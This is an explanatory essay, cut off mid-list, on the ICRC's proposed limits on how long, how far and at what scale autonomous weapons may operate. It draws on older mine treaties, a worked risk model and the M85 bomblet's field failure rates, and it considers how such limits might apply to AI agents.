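# Limits on how long and how far autonomous weapons may operate, and what they offer as a model for AI agents

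## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would a limit on time or area restrict?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. United Nations documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, while newspapers usually call them "killer robots". Some are old and simple, such as landmines, while others use artificial intelligence to recognise their targets. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether autonomous weapons need new rules. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, recommended that such rules include limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate after activation, over what area, and at what scale.

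### A definition by function

As the ICRC describes it, a person launches the weapon or switches it on, and its sensors then detect something in the surroundings. Software compares the reading with a stored description of a kind of target (the "target profile"), and a match triggers the strike. The person has therefore chosen a kind of target and when to launch, but not the particular object the weapon hits, and may not know where or when it will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives heat, movement, weight and electromagnetic signals as examples of sensor readings, and the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle as an example of a profile. None of this requires AI, and a mine that explodes under a certain weight fits the definition. *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, an earlier ICRC statement to diplomats,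 argued that the standard should be the degree of human control and that technological sophistication was irrelevant.

A remotely piloted drone may fly itself between waypoints, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person watching its camera picks the target and fires. An ordinary homing missile is not one either, because it steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has already chosen. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has defined in advance. A warship's close-in defence gun is an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode, even if a sailor is standing by to halt it. In that mode, a radar detects incoming missiles and the gun fires at whatever fits the profile, because a crew would often be too slow to approve each burst.

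A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in striking it. Some models send video to an operator who picks the target, while others pick it using their own sensors and software, so the ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

People in the field often describe these differences by a human's place in a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the ship's gun. A human *out of* the loop cannot intervene after activation, like someone who has laid a mine. The ICRC's definition covers the last two, so people can still stop some of the weapons it counts as autonomous. These terms fit the homing missile rather badly, because a person chose its target but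 nobody may be able to call it back after launch.

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A commander expects enemy air-defence radars somewhere in a valley that her aircraft must cross. She launches a single loitering munition that carries a stored profile of the radars' emissions and has 90 minutes to search a box on the map measuring 20 kilometres by 10. The munition has no radio link. She has good reason to think the box contains radars of this type, but she does not know whether the munition will find one, which one it will strike, or when.

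### The law that the commander has to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs this launch. Its rules on fighting apply to an "attack", which in IHL means an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. For each attack, three duties matter most:

- *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. The commander may strike an air-defence radar and may not strike the radar of a civilian airport.
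- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if she should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A radar that is a lawful target in an empty field may be an unlawful one in the courtyard of a full apartment block.
- *Precautions* are the feasible steps that spare civilians, for instance looking at fresh images of the valley before launch and postponing if a column of refugees is on the road.

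The ICRC insists that these duties bind people. Some of the rules explicitly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the ICRC's view, a machine may carry out technical tasks such as matching a signal to a profile, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgment. The ICRC also rejects saying that an autonomous weapon makes a "decision", because it holds that a human always makes the decision to launch.

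A soldier who aims at a radar can look at what stands next to it, but the commander in the example has to judge distinction and proportionality before launch, for a target she has not identified and surroundings that may change during the hour and a half of the search. It can also be unclear what counts as one attack. A single munition that destroys itself in one strike plausibly makes one attack. If she sends twenty into the same area, it is less clear whether she needs to make one legal judgement or twenty. Much of the argument for limits depends on keeping each attack small enough for a person to assess.

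The ICRC can press this reading on governments because it has a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL, but states make the law. They have mostly tried to regulate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties decide by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal with wide support, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. Since 2017, national delegations have done the detailed work in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where they discuss autonomous weapons and draft elements of a possible instrument. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

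### What the three limits restrict

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target human beings. It would permit the rest under restrictions, including limits on duration, area and scale. The ICRC (2026) calls this a "two-tier" approach.

A duration limit caps how long the weapon may act before it must stop or return to a human. In the valley example, the limit is 90 minutes, after which the munition has to fly home, disable itself or blow up harmlessly. An area limit (the ICRC says "geographical scope") restricts where the weapon may search and strike, which in the example is the box of 200 square kilometres. A scale limit caps how much the system may do, measured by the number of engagements or of units operating together. A single munition that can strike only once needs no separate scale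 limit, but someone has to set one for a swarm or for a gun with a full magazine.

Limits on time and area are loosely connected. Suppose that the munition cruises at 150 kilometres an hour. In 90 minutes it can cover 225 kilometres, so with a timer and no box it could in principle strike anywhere in a circle of about 159,000 square kilometres, some 800 times the size of the box. A time limit therefore also limits area, but the area is far too wide for anybody to survey before launch. A small area, however, does not imply a short duration. A landmine typically explodes once and threatens a few metres of ground, so its area and scale are both small, but unless someone builds in a time limit, a person may step on it and set it off years after the war.

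Limits on time and area are easily confused with two other kinds of restriction, which the ICRC lists separately, most recently in a March 2026 restatement (ICRC, 2026). Limits on the *type of target* restrict what the weapon may strike. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to things that are military by their nature, such as an air-defence radar. If the munition's stored profile also matches a civilian harbour radar, a smaller box makes the munition less likely to encounter one but does not correct the profile. A *duty to supervise* requires someone to follow events while the weapon operates and to be able to step in or switch it off. The munition in the example has no radio link, so it would not meet this requirement however short its flight. A crew could, however, supervise a ship's gun continuously for a month without any limit on its duration of use.

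The ICRC also lists a restriction on the *situation* of use, which would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Unlike a limit on area, which stays fixed, this condition can stop being met if civilians enter the area, for example on a bus.

Armed forces already follow several of these restrictions, more by habit than by treaty. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, most often where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. Fixing a gun to a deck or a gate already provides much of its area limit, but the ICRC points out that military investment is moving towards swarms and "offensive" systems such as loitering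 munitions, which search for their targets. Someone has to decide how long and how far those weapons may operate.

### Why the question now arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, a web browser or a user's accounts. Most agents have nothing to do with weapons, but the order of events resembles the one in the valley. A person states a goal and starts the agent, and the software then determines which files it alters, which sites it contacts and when, without the person knowing these details in advance. The volume of such work has grown quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, reports figures from the AI company OpenAI, where agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day. An agent workday is eight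 hours of continuous operation, so 5.7 of them come to more than 45 hours. Agents can run for that long in one day only because researchers use several at once, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four. The figure therefore reflects the scale of use more than the length of any single run.

People usually turn to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from the time the humans took. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success falls to one half. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,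 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the news site The Information and gives no success rate for them.

According to METR, the time horizon expresses a task's difficulty in human time, not how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Even at five times human speed, an agent would still spend eight hours on a task that takes a person a forty-hour working week.

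The measurement is also imprecise. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on that set, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The new set contains much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the figures for how long they take humans are mostly estimates. A month earlier, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, had advised reading such horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks come to include longer tasks.

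Agents also score lower on real work than on test tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October at 46% on in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% on those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam uses a higher standard of 80% success. He estimates that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure that includes some adjustments of his own, and about nine minutes at Google.

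Knowing which of these numbers is right matters less for setting limits than for forecasting, because an agent that fails at a four-hour task may still have acted for an hour or two with somebody's credentials before anyone notices the failure.

The ICRC proposed its limits with munitions in mind, so the first question is whether capping a weapon's duration, area and scale of operation leaves the commander in control of what happens where the weapon is used. If it does, the next question is what carries over to an AI agent, which has a running time but no flight path or geographic area of operation.

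## How are limits on duration, area and scale supposed to keep a human in control?

The ICRC wants these limits so that a person can judge, before launch, every strike an autonomous weapon might make. The commander in the valley cannot choose which radar her munition will hit. But if it can strike only within the next 90 minutes, and only inside an area she has studied, she can at least think through what it might hit and who might be nearby.

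This is a modest notion of control, since the person need not steer the weapon. According to the ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, IHL requires human control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage. A munition without a radio link could in principle meet that standard if its user knew enough about the valley and confined the munition tightly enough.

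### Two bans and four kinds of restriction

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For years it left open whether these should be laws, policy standards or shared practices. In a position dated 12 May 2021, it recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules, with two bans and four kinds of restriction on the weapons not banned (ICRC, 2021).

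The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so a weapon that is predictable on the open sea might be banned in a city. The ICRC reasons that a commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike can neither confine the weapon's effects nor explain afterwards why it hit a particular object. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC names two likely candidates for the ban: weapons whose software keeps learning after launch, and complex swarms whose members together behave in ways nobody programmed.

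Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's recommendations, the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so the line between a banned weapon and a restricted one is a matter of degree. Tight limits on time and area can move a weapon from the banned category to the restricted one, because there is less to predict in half an hour over a few square kilometres.

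The ICRC has both ethical and legal reasons for the ban on weapons that target people. Its ethical objection is to a machine process determining who lives and who dies. The legal problem is that a soldier who is a lawful target can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, and IHL then protects him. The ICRC doubts that any stored profile could capture all the ways people surrender or react to injury. A limit on duration offers little help here, because a judgement about a person may be out of date before even a very short flight ends.

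The remaining weapons would face restrictions on target type, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and would require human supervision. The ICRC says the limits on duration, area and scale are partly meant to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". Its 2024 submission turns these limits into draft treaty language on location, time and the number of engagements. The submission also extends the supervision requirement, so that a weapon nobody can switch off in time must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup feature that leaves it inoperable.

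The 2021 position gives no figures for minutes, square kilometres or strikes. The ICRC took its categories largely from what armed forces already do, and on its web page *Autonomous weapons* it says its recommendations as a whole are in line with current military practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that every existing autonomous weapon lets a human set where, when and for how long it may operate, and against which types of target. Some also have fail-safes that cancel the mission or destroy the weapon in situations it was not programmed for.

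That practice may be changing. In 2021 the ICRC reported that most autonomous weapons ran in autonomous mode only for short periods. Its 2025 account of military practice repeats the points about targets, civilians, fixed positions and supervision, but no longer mentions short periods. The ICRC does not explain the omission, so it may mean nothing. But in the same paper the ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening their constraints on where they use these weapons and against what. A treaty that only codified the practice of 2021 would have required little change from armed forces that year, but would require more with each year that their practice loosens.

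### Why a judgement made at launch goes stale

The argument for limiting duration, area and scale starts from the fact that the commander does not know at launch which radar the munition will strike, when or where. Yet she must judge whether the strike will be lawful, which depends on the circumstances when it happens. An object is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Whether the strike is proportionate depends on who is near the radar when the munition arrives.

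Such circumstances change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A house stops being a military objective when the enemy troops inside leave. A military radar remains a military objective, which is why the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to such targets, but a family may still take shelter beside it.

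The military advantage of a strike can also lapse. The ICRC considers a case similar to the valley example, in which loitering munitions are launched against radars as part of a larger air attack. It allows the commander to value each strike by its contribution to the whole attack, provided that the attack is a finite event with defined limits. Once her aircraft have crossed the valley and returned, she can hardly count their safety as a reason to destroy another radar. This suggests that the munition's search should end when the operation that justifies it does.

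Lawyers disagree about when she has to make these judgements because they disagree about when an attack begins. On one view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, since from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have found it yet. The ICRC takes the same position in its 2025 paper. It also argues that humans must make the legal assessment, and that they must do so before activation because no human takes part in selecting the target afterwards.

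The ICRC counts each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a specific object as a separate attack, and it treats each attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. A commander who launches twenty munitions into the same area may therefore begin up to twenty attacks at once, and she has to be satisfied beforehand that each will be lawful. This is the legal basis for a limit on scale. The number of judgements grows with the number of strikes, while the time and staff available to make them may stay the same.

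The commander cannot know which strikes will happen, so she has to assess every strike that could happen across the whole area and period, and allow for any change she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of potential outcomes. A limit on area makes the assessment feasible because her staff can study recent images of the permitted area, but not of everywhere the munition could otherwise fly.

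After launch, the limits leave less opportunity for conditions in the target area to change. According to the ICRC's 2021 background paper, events are more likely to invalidate the user's original determinations when an attack lasts longer, covers a larger area or involves more strikes, and when the environment is more crowded or changes faster. Boulanin and colleagues describe the same problem as distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. They note that the gap between activation and strike could last from hours to months.

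A cap on flight time limits only part of this gap. Boulanin and colleagues note that circumstances may also change after a weapon is programmed but before it is activated. If the images of the valley are already three hours old at launch, the commander's knowledge will be four and a half hours old at the end of a 90-minute search. A duration limit that starts at launch therefore also needs a rule about how recent the information must be. The ICRC finds such a rule in the existing duty of precaution, which it interprets as requiring commanders to gather timely information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

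Boulanin and colleagues found that experts at a June 2019 workshop, held by SIPRI and the ICRC in Stockholm, disagreed about whether these judgements must always stay with people. Some saw the difficulties as technical and thought that a sufficiently capable weapon could one day take on more tasks, so its user would need to exercise less control during an attack. Others saw a permanent legal limit, because they read the law as requiring value judgements that no sensor or program can make. Both groups agreed that users must for now control how the weapon operates, the environment in which they use it, and the interaction between human and machine. If the technical view is right, states could relax the limits as the weapons improve.

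Better technology would help with part of the problem. A munition that recognised a refugee column and turned away would be acting on more recent information than the commander had at launch. But it would not settle whether destroying a particular radar was worth the danger to people nearby, and the second camp reserves that judgement for humans. Better sensors could therefore weaken the factual claim about how quickly circumstances change, but not the legal claim about who must judge them.

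Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines may comply with IHL better than soldiers do. The ICRC replies that this is the wrong comparison, because humans are responsible for the attack in either case. It would instead compare people who choose their weapons' targets with people who don't, and it expects the second group always to find it harder to foresee the effects. That is reasonable if everything else is equal, but the ICRC offers no measurements to support it. The operator of a remotely piloted drone with a poor video link may have a worse view of the target than a commander has of a well-surveyed area where an autonomous weapon operates.

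### What the restrictions do for one another

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three kinds of control. *Controls on the weapon's parameters of use* cover the type of target, the task, the time and area of operation, the effects, and any mechanism for deactivation. *Controls on the environment* keep the weapon and civilians apart, for example with fences or an exclusion zone. *Controls through human–machine interaction* let a person watch the weapon and intervene. The ICRC's four restrictions fit this scheme. Limits on target, duration, area and scale are controls on the weapon's parameters of use, the limit on situations is a control on the environment, and the supervision requirement is a control through human–machine interaction.

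The measures can compensate for one another to some extent. If no civilians are in an area and none can enter, the commander's assumptions will hold for longer, and she can allow a longer search. If the targets stand among civilians, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that she cannot rely on planning assumptions alone and would have to make up for the lost predictability by other means, such as live supervision of the whole operation and tighter limits on time and space. Similarly, a target profile that matches only enemy submarines carries less risk over a long patrol than one that matches utility trucks, which fleeing civilians also drive.

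Some of the restrictions also make others easier to meet. The ICRC observes that limits on space, time and scale make supervision more practical, because an operator can follow one weapon over a few square kilometres more easily than a dozen over a province. Supervision, in turn, can deal with changes that planning missed. If the munition in the valley had a radio link and a camera, the commander could call it off when a bus stopped beside the radar, so she could justify a somewhat longer search.

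Without the link, whether her use of the munition meets the ICRC's recommendations depends on which ICRC text one reads. The 2021 position calls for supervision and timely deactivation without qualification. The 2024 wording calls for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and allows self-destruction or self-neutralisation where a human cannot step in. The munition might meet the 2024 version if it could also destroy or neutralise itself. That feature would keep it from becoming a lasting hazard, but would not protect a bus that stopped beside the radar in the fortieth minute.

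Boulanin and colleagues doubt that controls on the weapon alone would be enough in most of today's fighting, because the surroundings change too much. They expect the law to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. The ICRC adds in its 2025 paper that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Even if an autonomous weapon is limited in duration and area, the commander may have to choose another weapon if it is feasible to use and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

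### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how time, area and scale combine. This illustrative model is not the ICRC's, and its figures are invented. Suppose unforeseen encounters with protected people or objects, such as a bus that pulls up next to a radar, occur independently of one another at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of encounters during a mission is then *r* × area × time.

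To obtain the chance of at least one encounter, divide the mission into a very large number *n* of small pieces of space and time. Each piece has a chance of (*r* × area × time)/*n* of containing an encounter. The chance that all *n* pieces are free of encounters approaches exp(−*r* × area × time) as *n* grows, so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*r* × area × time).

With *r* = 0.002, or one encounter for every 500 square kilometres watched for an hour, the results are as follows.

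| Mission | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon, 4 km², half an hour | 0.004 | about 0.4% |
| Ten weapons, each over a separate 4 km², half an hour | 0.04 | about 4% |
| The valley munition, 200 km², 90 minutes | 0.6 | about 45% |
| One weapon, 100 km², six hours | 1.2 | about 70% |

In this model, risk depends only on the product of area and time, so halving the area reduces it exactly as much as halving the time. Adding weapons over separate ground has the same effect as enlarging the area. A limit on duration alone, or on area alone, therefore constrains risk very little, because a commander can increase the other.

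Each of the other restrictions scales down the expected number of harmful encounters. Most encounters in the valley would not cause harm, because the munition homes in on radar emissions and a bus on an empty stretch of road emits none. If only one encounter in twenty would put a protected person or object in the path of a strike, the expected number of harmful encounters falls from 0.6 to 0.03, and the chance of at least one falls from 45% to about 3%. To reach the same figure without a restriction on targets, the commander would have to cut the search from 90 minutes to four and a half. Clearing civilians from the valley would lower *r*, and a supervisor who caught half of the remaining mistakes would halve the expected number of harmful encounters.

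The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. The first is that civilians are not spread evenly across an area. If nearly all traffic in the valley follows one road, and the road and its verges take up a tenth of the box, the commander can remove nearly all of the risk by excluding that tenth. Excluding a random tenth would remove much less. The shape and position of an area may therefore matter more than its size, although "geographical scope" can easily be read as meaning only size.

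The rate also changes when fighting spreads and people begin to flee. Suppose it starts at 0.002 and rises by another 0.002 every hour. The expected encounters on the half-hour mission over 4 square kilometres rise only from 0.004 to 0.005. On the six-hour mission over 100 square kilometres, they quadruple from 1.2 to 4.8, and at least one encounter becomes almost certain. When a situation is getting worse, cutting an hour from the end of a mission prevents more encounters than cutting an hour from the beginning, so limiting duration is more valuable than the simple model implies.

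Errors can also be correlated. The 4% figure for ten weapons assumes that they fail independently, but ten munitions of one model carry the same software and the same profile, so a condition that causes one to err may cause all of them to err. In the extreme case, the chance of any failure would stay at 0.4%, as for a single weapon, but all ten would fail together. The average harm would be the same as with independent failures, but when a failure did happen, it would typically do about ten times as much harm. Of the three limits, only the limit on scale directly caps how many weapons can fail together.

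The ICRC would have a more basic objection, since it holds that the assessments IHL requires cannot be reduced to a formula. That objection is fair if someone treats the 3% as a verdict on proportionality. A commander can use the model to estimate how long her assumptions are likely to hold, but not to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy a radar. In a real valley, she would also have only a rough idea of *r*.

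### Why no single number fits

One objection to limits on duration is that the length of an operation is a poor guide to its danger. A warship's close-in gun may run in automatic mode for weeks and harm nobody, whereas a swarm released over a town could do terrible damage in a minute. A universal cap of, say, one hour would force the ship's crew to keep interrupting a fairly safe defence and would not stop the swarm's attack.

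Invented figures for the same model show how large the difference can be. If the gun covers 10 square kilometres of open sea, and unforeseen encounters occur at a rate of one per million square kilometres per hour, the chance of at least one over 30 days is about 0.7%. If a hundred munitions each search a separate square kilometre of a town for one minute, and the rate there is one per two square kilometres per hour, the chance is about 57%, even though the gun operates more than 40,000 times as long as the swarm.

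The objection succeeds against any single number, but the ICRC does not propose one. It recommends a combination of limits, and different limits constrain different weapons. Boulanin and colleagues state that the duration and area IHL permits depend on a range of factors, including the nature of the weapon and its location. The gun can operate for a long time because it engages incoming missiles, stays attached to its ship and has a crew beside it, and because naval forces use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away. A time limit achieves almost nothing for the swarm, since the harm happens before the time runs out. The restrictions that matter for the swarm are the limit on the number of engagements, the exclusion of places with civilians and, if nobody can predict how it will behave, the outright ban.

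Even for the gun, however, weeks of operation carry some risk, because they strain supervision. People are poor at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and the more reliable they believe it to be, the less closely they watch. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The commander in charge of the Patriots described the task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A sensible duration limit for a fixed system might therefore apply to each supervisor's shift, with the gun left on when crews change.

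The ICRC's flexible approach has its own drawback. It requires limits without fixing their size, so whoever applies the rule decides how large they are. Two careful commanders could set different operating areas in the same valley, and a careless government could authorise a month-long search over a whole province and call it limited. Some older treaties on mines and munitions avoid this problem with fixed timers and numbers, but each of those figures covers one familiar kind of device.

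The ICRC's phrase about "a specific attack" offers a rough test. A mission is too long, too wide or too large if its commander could not have assessed, at launch, every strike it might produce. An investigator could apply this test afterwards by asking what the commander knew about the valley, how old that information was and which changes the commander should have foreseen. Another state would find it much harder to check compliance in advance, because the answer depends on the commander's information, and an inspector who examined the munition would find only a timer and a set of coordinates.

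## What do older arms treaties and military rules show about such limits?

Since 1907, governments have written several rules, mostly about mines, that limit how long or how far a weapon may act after a person has left it. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon covers mines, so these rules are the closest thing there is to a trial of limits on duration, area and scale.

### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

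Both navies laid contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and mines that drifted loose kept sinking merchant and fishing vessels after the fighting ended. Delegates at the Second Hague Peace Conference responded with Hague Convention VIII (text published by the U.S. State Department). Article 1 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss their target.

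The one-hour rule limits duration. The rule on moorings works more like an area limit, since the cable holds the mine in a known place and the mine has to disarm itself if it breaks loose. The torpedo rule ties the limit to the task, because a torpedo that has missed its target has nothing left to do.

The one-hour limit on an unanchored mine also has to limit the area it can reach. In a current of two knots (an illustrative speed), the mine drifts less than four kilometres before it becomes harmless, so it stays within a circle of about 43 square kilometres. The loitering munition in the valley example, flying at 150 kilometres an hour on the same timer, could reach anywhere within about 71,000 square kilometres. One hour would therefore be a poor limit to copy into a treaty on aircraft, even though it was sensible for drifting mines.

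The rest of the convention is much looser. It sets no fixed lifetime for an anchored mine that stays in place. Warring states "undertake to do their utmost" to render such mines harmless "within a limited time" and, if they stop watching the mines, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Article 2 forbids laying mines off enemy ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. States whose mines did not yet meet the rules promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

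Article 7 weakened the convention most, because it makes the convention apply only if every state fighting in the war is a party. A single outsider therefore releases all the others. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* lists Bulgaria as having signed in 1907 but never ratified. Its entry into the First World War in 1915 would therefore have been enough to release every state from the one-hour rule. A later legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since its adoption. The convention also covers only contact mines, so it misses modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The same history nonetheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the body of rules that bind states through general practice.

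The delegates expected to revise the convention. They gave it an initial term of seven years and promised to reopen the question six months before that term ended. It entered into force on 26 January 1910, so the question was due to be reopened in July 1916, during the First World War. The Third Peace Conference, which might have revised the convention, never met.

### A timer or a fence

Ninety years after the Hague conference, states wrote much more exact rules for mines on land. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the CCW, is strictest about anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each of these mines must have a mechanism that destroys it after a set time and a back-up, called self-deactivation, that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

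Under the protocol, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain live after 30 days and up to ten after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in only 1% of mines, a back-up that fails in 10% of those is enough to meet the limit.

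These standards apply to how manufacturers design and build a mine, and proving that a mine meets them can take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one mine in a thousand survives, a tester would have to run about 3,000 mines for 120 days and find none still working, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. For the 10% requirement, 29 mines without a failure would be enough. Testing the two mechanisms separately would take far fewer than 3,000 mines, but the tester would have to assume that the mechanisms fail independently, when something like a winter in a damp depot might ruin both.

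Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same figures, but an army may use mines with no timer if it marks the mined area, fences or otherwise protects it so that civilians stay out, and has military personnel monitor it. The army must also clear the mines before it abandons the area, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. It may go without the marking and fence for up to 72 hours if the mines stand on or above the ground and throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. These mines must be right beside the unit that placed them, and soldiers must keep civilians away.

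| Anti-personnel mine | Time | Area | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered from a distance | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 days | Army records the estimated location | None required |
| Laid by hand, no fence | The same | Army records the location | None required |
| Laid by hand, fenced | No timer, but cleared before the army leaves | Marked and protected perimeter | Soldiers monitor the area |
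| Directional, no fence | 72 hours | Right beside the unit that placed it | Soldiers monitor the area |

The law lets an army leave its mines active for years if it can keep civilians out and keep watching the area. Otherwise, the mines must stop working after a set time. More than two decades later, Boulanin and colleagues described the same trade-off for autonomous weapons in general.

A timer runs whether or not anyone is there, but a fence and a guard depend on the army holding the ground. The protocol relieves an army of its duties to monitor and clear the mines if enemy action forces it out of the area. The enemy must then maintain the protection "to the maximum extent feasible". Mines without timers may therefore lose their guards just when fighting passes over them and civilians are on the move. An autonomous weapon that relied on live supervision alone would have the same weakness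 if the enemy jammed its radio link, which is a reason to require a timer as well as an operator.

The protocol is vague again on anti-vehicle mines. Scattered ones need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and they should stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose the army placed them for. In principle this is a better rule than the 30-day limit, because it ties the weapon's life to the reason for using it. But the army decides when the purpose has lapsed, and nobody can determine that purpose by inspecting the mine. Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines have no such requirement. Diplomats tried to close the gap, and a United Nations document from the 2006 talks lists "active life" and detectability as the most controversial issues. The CCW parties never reached the consensus needed for a protocol on the subject.

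States could delay applying even the firm figures to existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, a period that ended in December 2007. Dutch Treaty Database records show that Belarus cited this clause in 2004. During the delay, a scattered mine still had to meet either the self-destruct or the self-deactivation standard. The long deadline was an improvement on the 1907 wording, "as soon as possible", because other states could at least tell when it had passed.

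### What happened to a self-destruct mechanism in war

The figures in a treaty matter only if the mechanisms work outside a test range. The best-known evidence comes from the M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. An artillery shell releases around fifty over a target area. They should explode on impact, and a self-destruct fuze is supposed to destroy any that do not. Manufacturers and armed forces cited failure rates of about 1% or less in tests, and some governments presented the M85 as a cluster weapon that left no lasting danger.

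Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined that claim in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, which the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid published in 2007. They reviewed the test record and studied strike sites in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblets in 2006. At individual sites, they compared the number of bomblets that had probably landed with the number found unexploded. This gave an estimated failure rate of 5% to 10%, compared with about 1% in the tests.

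These counts are rough because the investigators had to estimate how many bomblets each strike had delivered. They could also easily miss duds buried in soft soil, which would make the true dud rate higher. Still, counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap of five to ten times. Test crews usually fire well-kept munitions at firm, open ground, whereas bomblets in Lebanon fell on slopes, orchards and buildings.

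The result does not transfer directly to mines, because the M85's self-destruct fuze has to work in a bomblet that has just landed violently and already failed once, while a mine's timer runs in a device that is otherwise in order. The doubt about test figures does carry over to mines. It also applies to an autonomous weapon's fail-safe, because the self-destruct mechanism of the munition in the valley matters most when something else has gone wrong with the munition.

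In 2008, the year after the study, states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans weapons that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, but in the United Nations copy of the text the definition leaves out munitions with certain characteristics, which are there to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The conditions appear in full in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), from the notes to the British law that carries out the convention. A munition must meet every one of them:

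- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
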